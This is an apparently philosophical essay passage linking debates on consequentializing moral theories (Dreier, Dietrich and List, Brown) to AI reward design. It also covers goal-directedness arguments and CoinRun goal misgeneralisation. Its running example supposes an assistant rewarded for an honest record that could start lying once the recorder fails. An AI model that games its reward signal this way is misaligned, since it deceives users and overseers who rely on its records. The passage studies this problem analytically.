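People who recommend the same choices can come to disagree when they change their minds about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who both think we should maximise pleasure, one because a perfectly good God wants us to and the other because the outcome is best. If the first became convinced that God wanted us to torture children, she would have to conclude that torturing them was right, but the second wouldn't.

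Someone who agrees with Dreier could reply that this is a difference in choices, since the two would act differently if their beliefs changed. They could add that if no change of belief or circumstance could make the two act differently, it is unclear what they would disagree about. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, compare this with a dispute about science. When two theories predict all the same observations, some philosophers think it matters little which we accept, while others think at most one can be true. Dietrich and List argue that anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should take the second view.

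We don't have to settle this for rewards A and B, because the difference in reasons can show up in choices. The philosopher Schwarz gives the example of someone who chooses coffee over peppermint tea because she likes the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, the theory that she wants a red cup predicts the same choice. Serving the coffee in blue cups would show which theory is right. Similarly, when a recorder is faulty, an honest answer may not produce an honest record.

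Schroeder also objects to Dreier that how good an act is can differ from how worth choosing it is. He borrows a theory from Robert Nozick on which we should maximise happiness but never sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees and one person's gain can outweigh another's loss, but the restriction is all or nothing. A single ranking hides this difference. For example, it might place a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes next to someone who gives slightly too little to charity, because both fall just short of what is permissible. Yet the doctor did more good than she could have done permissibly, and Schroeder suggests that the two cases may call for different punishment or forgiveness.

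A reward loses information in the same way. An answer that scores 0.4 could be slightly unhelpful, or very helpful but improper. An assistant can choose an answer without knowing which, but a designer needs to know in order to revise the scores after the rules change. The first premise is therefore more plausible for someone using an objective than for someone maintaining it.

Paul Hurley and others have pointed out that restating also works in both directions. A Kantian who thinks that right acts are those that respect humanity could add that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure. The resulting theory would give utilitarianism's verdicts with a Kantian explanation. So being able to restate a rule as a ranking of outcomes doesn't show that the rule was about outcomes. Likewise, rewriting A as B doesn't show that A was about states. This is no objection to Dreier's view,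 since he thinks the two forms are interchangeable.

### Which choices have to match?

The second premise is true or false depending on which choices we count:

- **The choices a perfectly trained assistant makes.** A and B agree, because both lead to constant honesty. But so does a reward that swaps the scores for evasion and lying, and that seems to be a different objective.
- **All choices between policies in one environment.** A and B still agree if the recorder works, and the swapped scores no longer count as the same.
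- **All choices in every possible environment.** A and B disagree if the recorder is faulty.

Dreier's argument requires the third reading, since it concerns theories whose verdicts could never differ. The first premise is much less plausible on the other two readings. If agreement in one environment were enough, wanting coffee and wanting a red cup would be the same objective in any café that served coffee only in red cups. So the third reading makes the first premise plausible but the second premise false.

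The philosophers' rewriting avoids this problem because their outcomes contain the act itself rather than a record of it. Abe can't break his promise without bringing about an outcome in which he broke it. If the assistant's state likewise contained its actual answer, A and B would agree in every possible environment. A language model's text does contain the actual answer, but a log that someone can edit contains only a record of it.

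Reward C, which is given for the record one step later than B, is a better test of the first premise. In an endless process with a positive discount factor, B and C rank policies identically in every environment. It seems reasonable to call the difference a mere matter of timing, like being paid at the start or end of the month.

Even a complete ranking of outcomes may not determine what to do. In an example from Frank Jackson, wonderful things will happen if he raises both arms, dreadful things if he raises only the left, and acceptable things if he raises neither. He could raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left he won't raise the right. Philosophers who agree about how good each outcome is still disagree about whether he should raise his left arm. Some say he should, because doing so is part of the best option, and others say he shouldn't, because the result will be dreadful.

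Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 5, raising the left arm is worth 10 if he does the rest as well as possible, but 0 given what he will really do. The 10 is like a value under Q*, and the 0 is like a value under Q^π for his actual policy. A reward therefore recommends an action only when combined with a rule for choosing, although this affects A and B equally.

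### A reward for any policy

If an objective is just a set of recommended choices, almost anything can have one. Take any deterministic policy π and define

R(s,a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

The policy π earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn. A policy that acts differently in any state it reaches earns less, so only policies that behave like π are optimal. For an assistant that always lies, the reward is 1 for a lie and 0 for any other answer.

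Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used a similar construction to argue that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to him, discusses his example of a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever its twitching causes and 0 to everything else. Someone who accepts the first premise could say that the robot has an objective, but "objective" would then mean little more than "behaviour".

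The construction depends on what the reward can be based on. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, and at each step it can stay or switch. If the reward depends only on which room the agent is in, and one room gives a higher reward, the best policy is to go to that room and stay there. Always staying and always switching are therefore optimal only if both rooms give the same reward.

If the state also records the agent's last action, the restriction disappears. For example, a reward of 1 for every state that records "stayed" makes always staying the only optimal behaviour. The claim that an agent maximises a reward based on states can therefore rule out some behaviour if the states are fixed in advance, but it may rule out nothing if we can add records to them afterwards.

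Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, worries about the same loss of content in ethics. If every moral theory were a form of consequentialism, "maximise the good" would mean no more than "do what is right". He argues that some theories resist the restatement if the options stay fixed. One is the view that an outcome is good enough if its total well-being is at least 80% of that of the best one available:

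| Well-being of the available outcomes | Permissible |
|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 120 and 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 100 and 80 |

If only the top-ranked outcomes are permissible, no single ranking fits both cases. In the first case, 100 is permissible and 80 isn't, so 100 must rank above 80. In the second, both are permissible, so they must rank equally.

Brown also excludes theories that give different people different aims, such as a theory that gives Abe a special concern with his own promises. Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that giving people different aims is compatible with values that are the same for everyone.

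Describing the options in more detail removes these limits. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest who never takes the biggest slice of cake. The guest may take the medium slice if there is a bigger one, but not if it is the biggest left, so no ranking of slices fits this rule. A ranking becomes possible if "the medium slice when a bigger one was available" counts as a separate option. Dietrich and List prove that if each option includes its whole context, some ranking fits any set of verdicts. But each option then occurs in only one context, so the ranking only restates the verdicts.

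### Ruling out empty objectives

Dietrich and List suggest limiting the features that a theory can appeal to, for example to ones that people find natural, simple or salient. This excludes the feature "being the option that π chooses in this context". People can still disagree about which features are natural, but even a rough limit prevents someone from inventing a new feature to fit each choice.

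*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes another test, based on prediction. It counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts the system's behaviour treats it as maximising something. A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over, and adding a model of the world and a utility function would make the program longer without improving its predictions. A chess program, however, is usually easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code.

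Shah replied that a version of this test based on what an observer finds useful proves too much, since many people find it easiest to predict their laptops by treating them as pursuing goals, but this is no reason to fear the laptops will take over the world. A test based on program length depends less on the observer, because changing the programming language changes the comparison by at most a constant. But it can't always identify the goal, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that reversing both the goal and the direction of optimisation adds almost no length to the program.

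A third test is whether one objective explains behaviour in several environments. "Reach the coin" failed this test for the CoinRun agents, which usually ran past the coin after researchers moved it. The test also needs a limit on how we describe states, because a reward for reaching the coin before the move and reaching the end of the level afterwards would also explain the agents' behaviour.

Rewards A and B are about equally simple and make the same predictions while the recorder works. Of the three tests, only the one that changes the environment can tell them apart, and it requires someone to break the recorder and see whether the assistant starts to lie.
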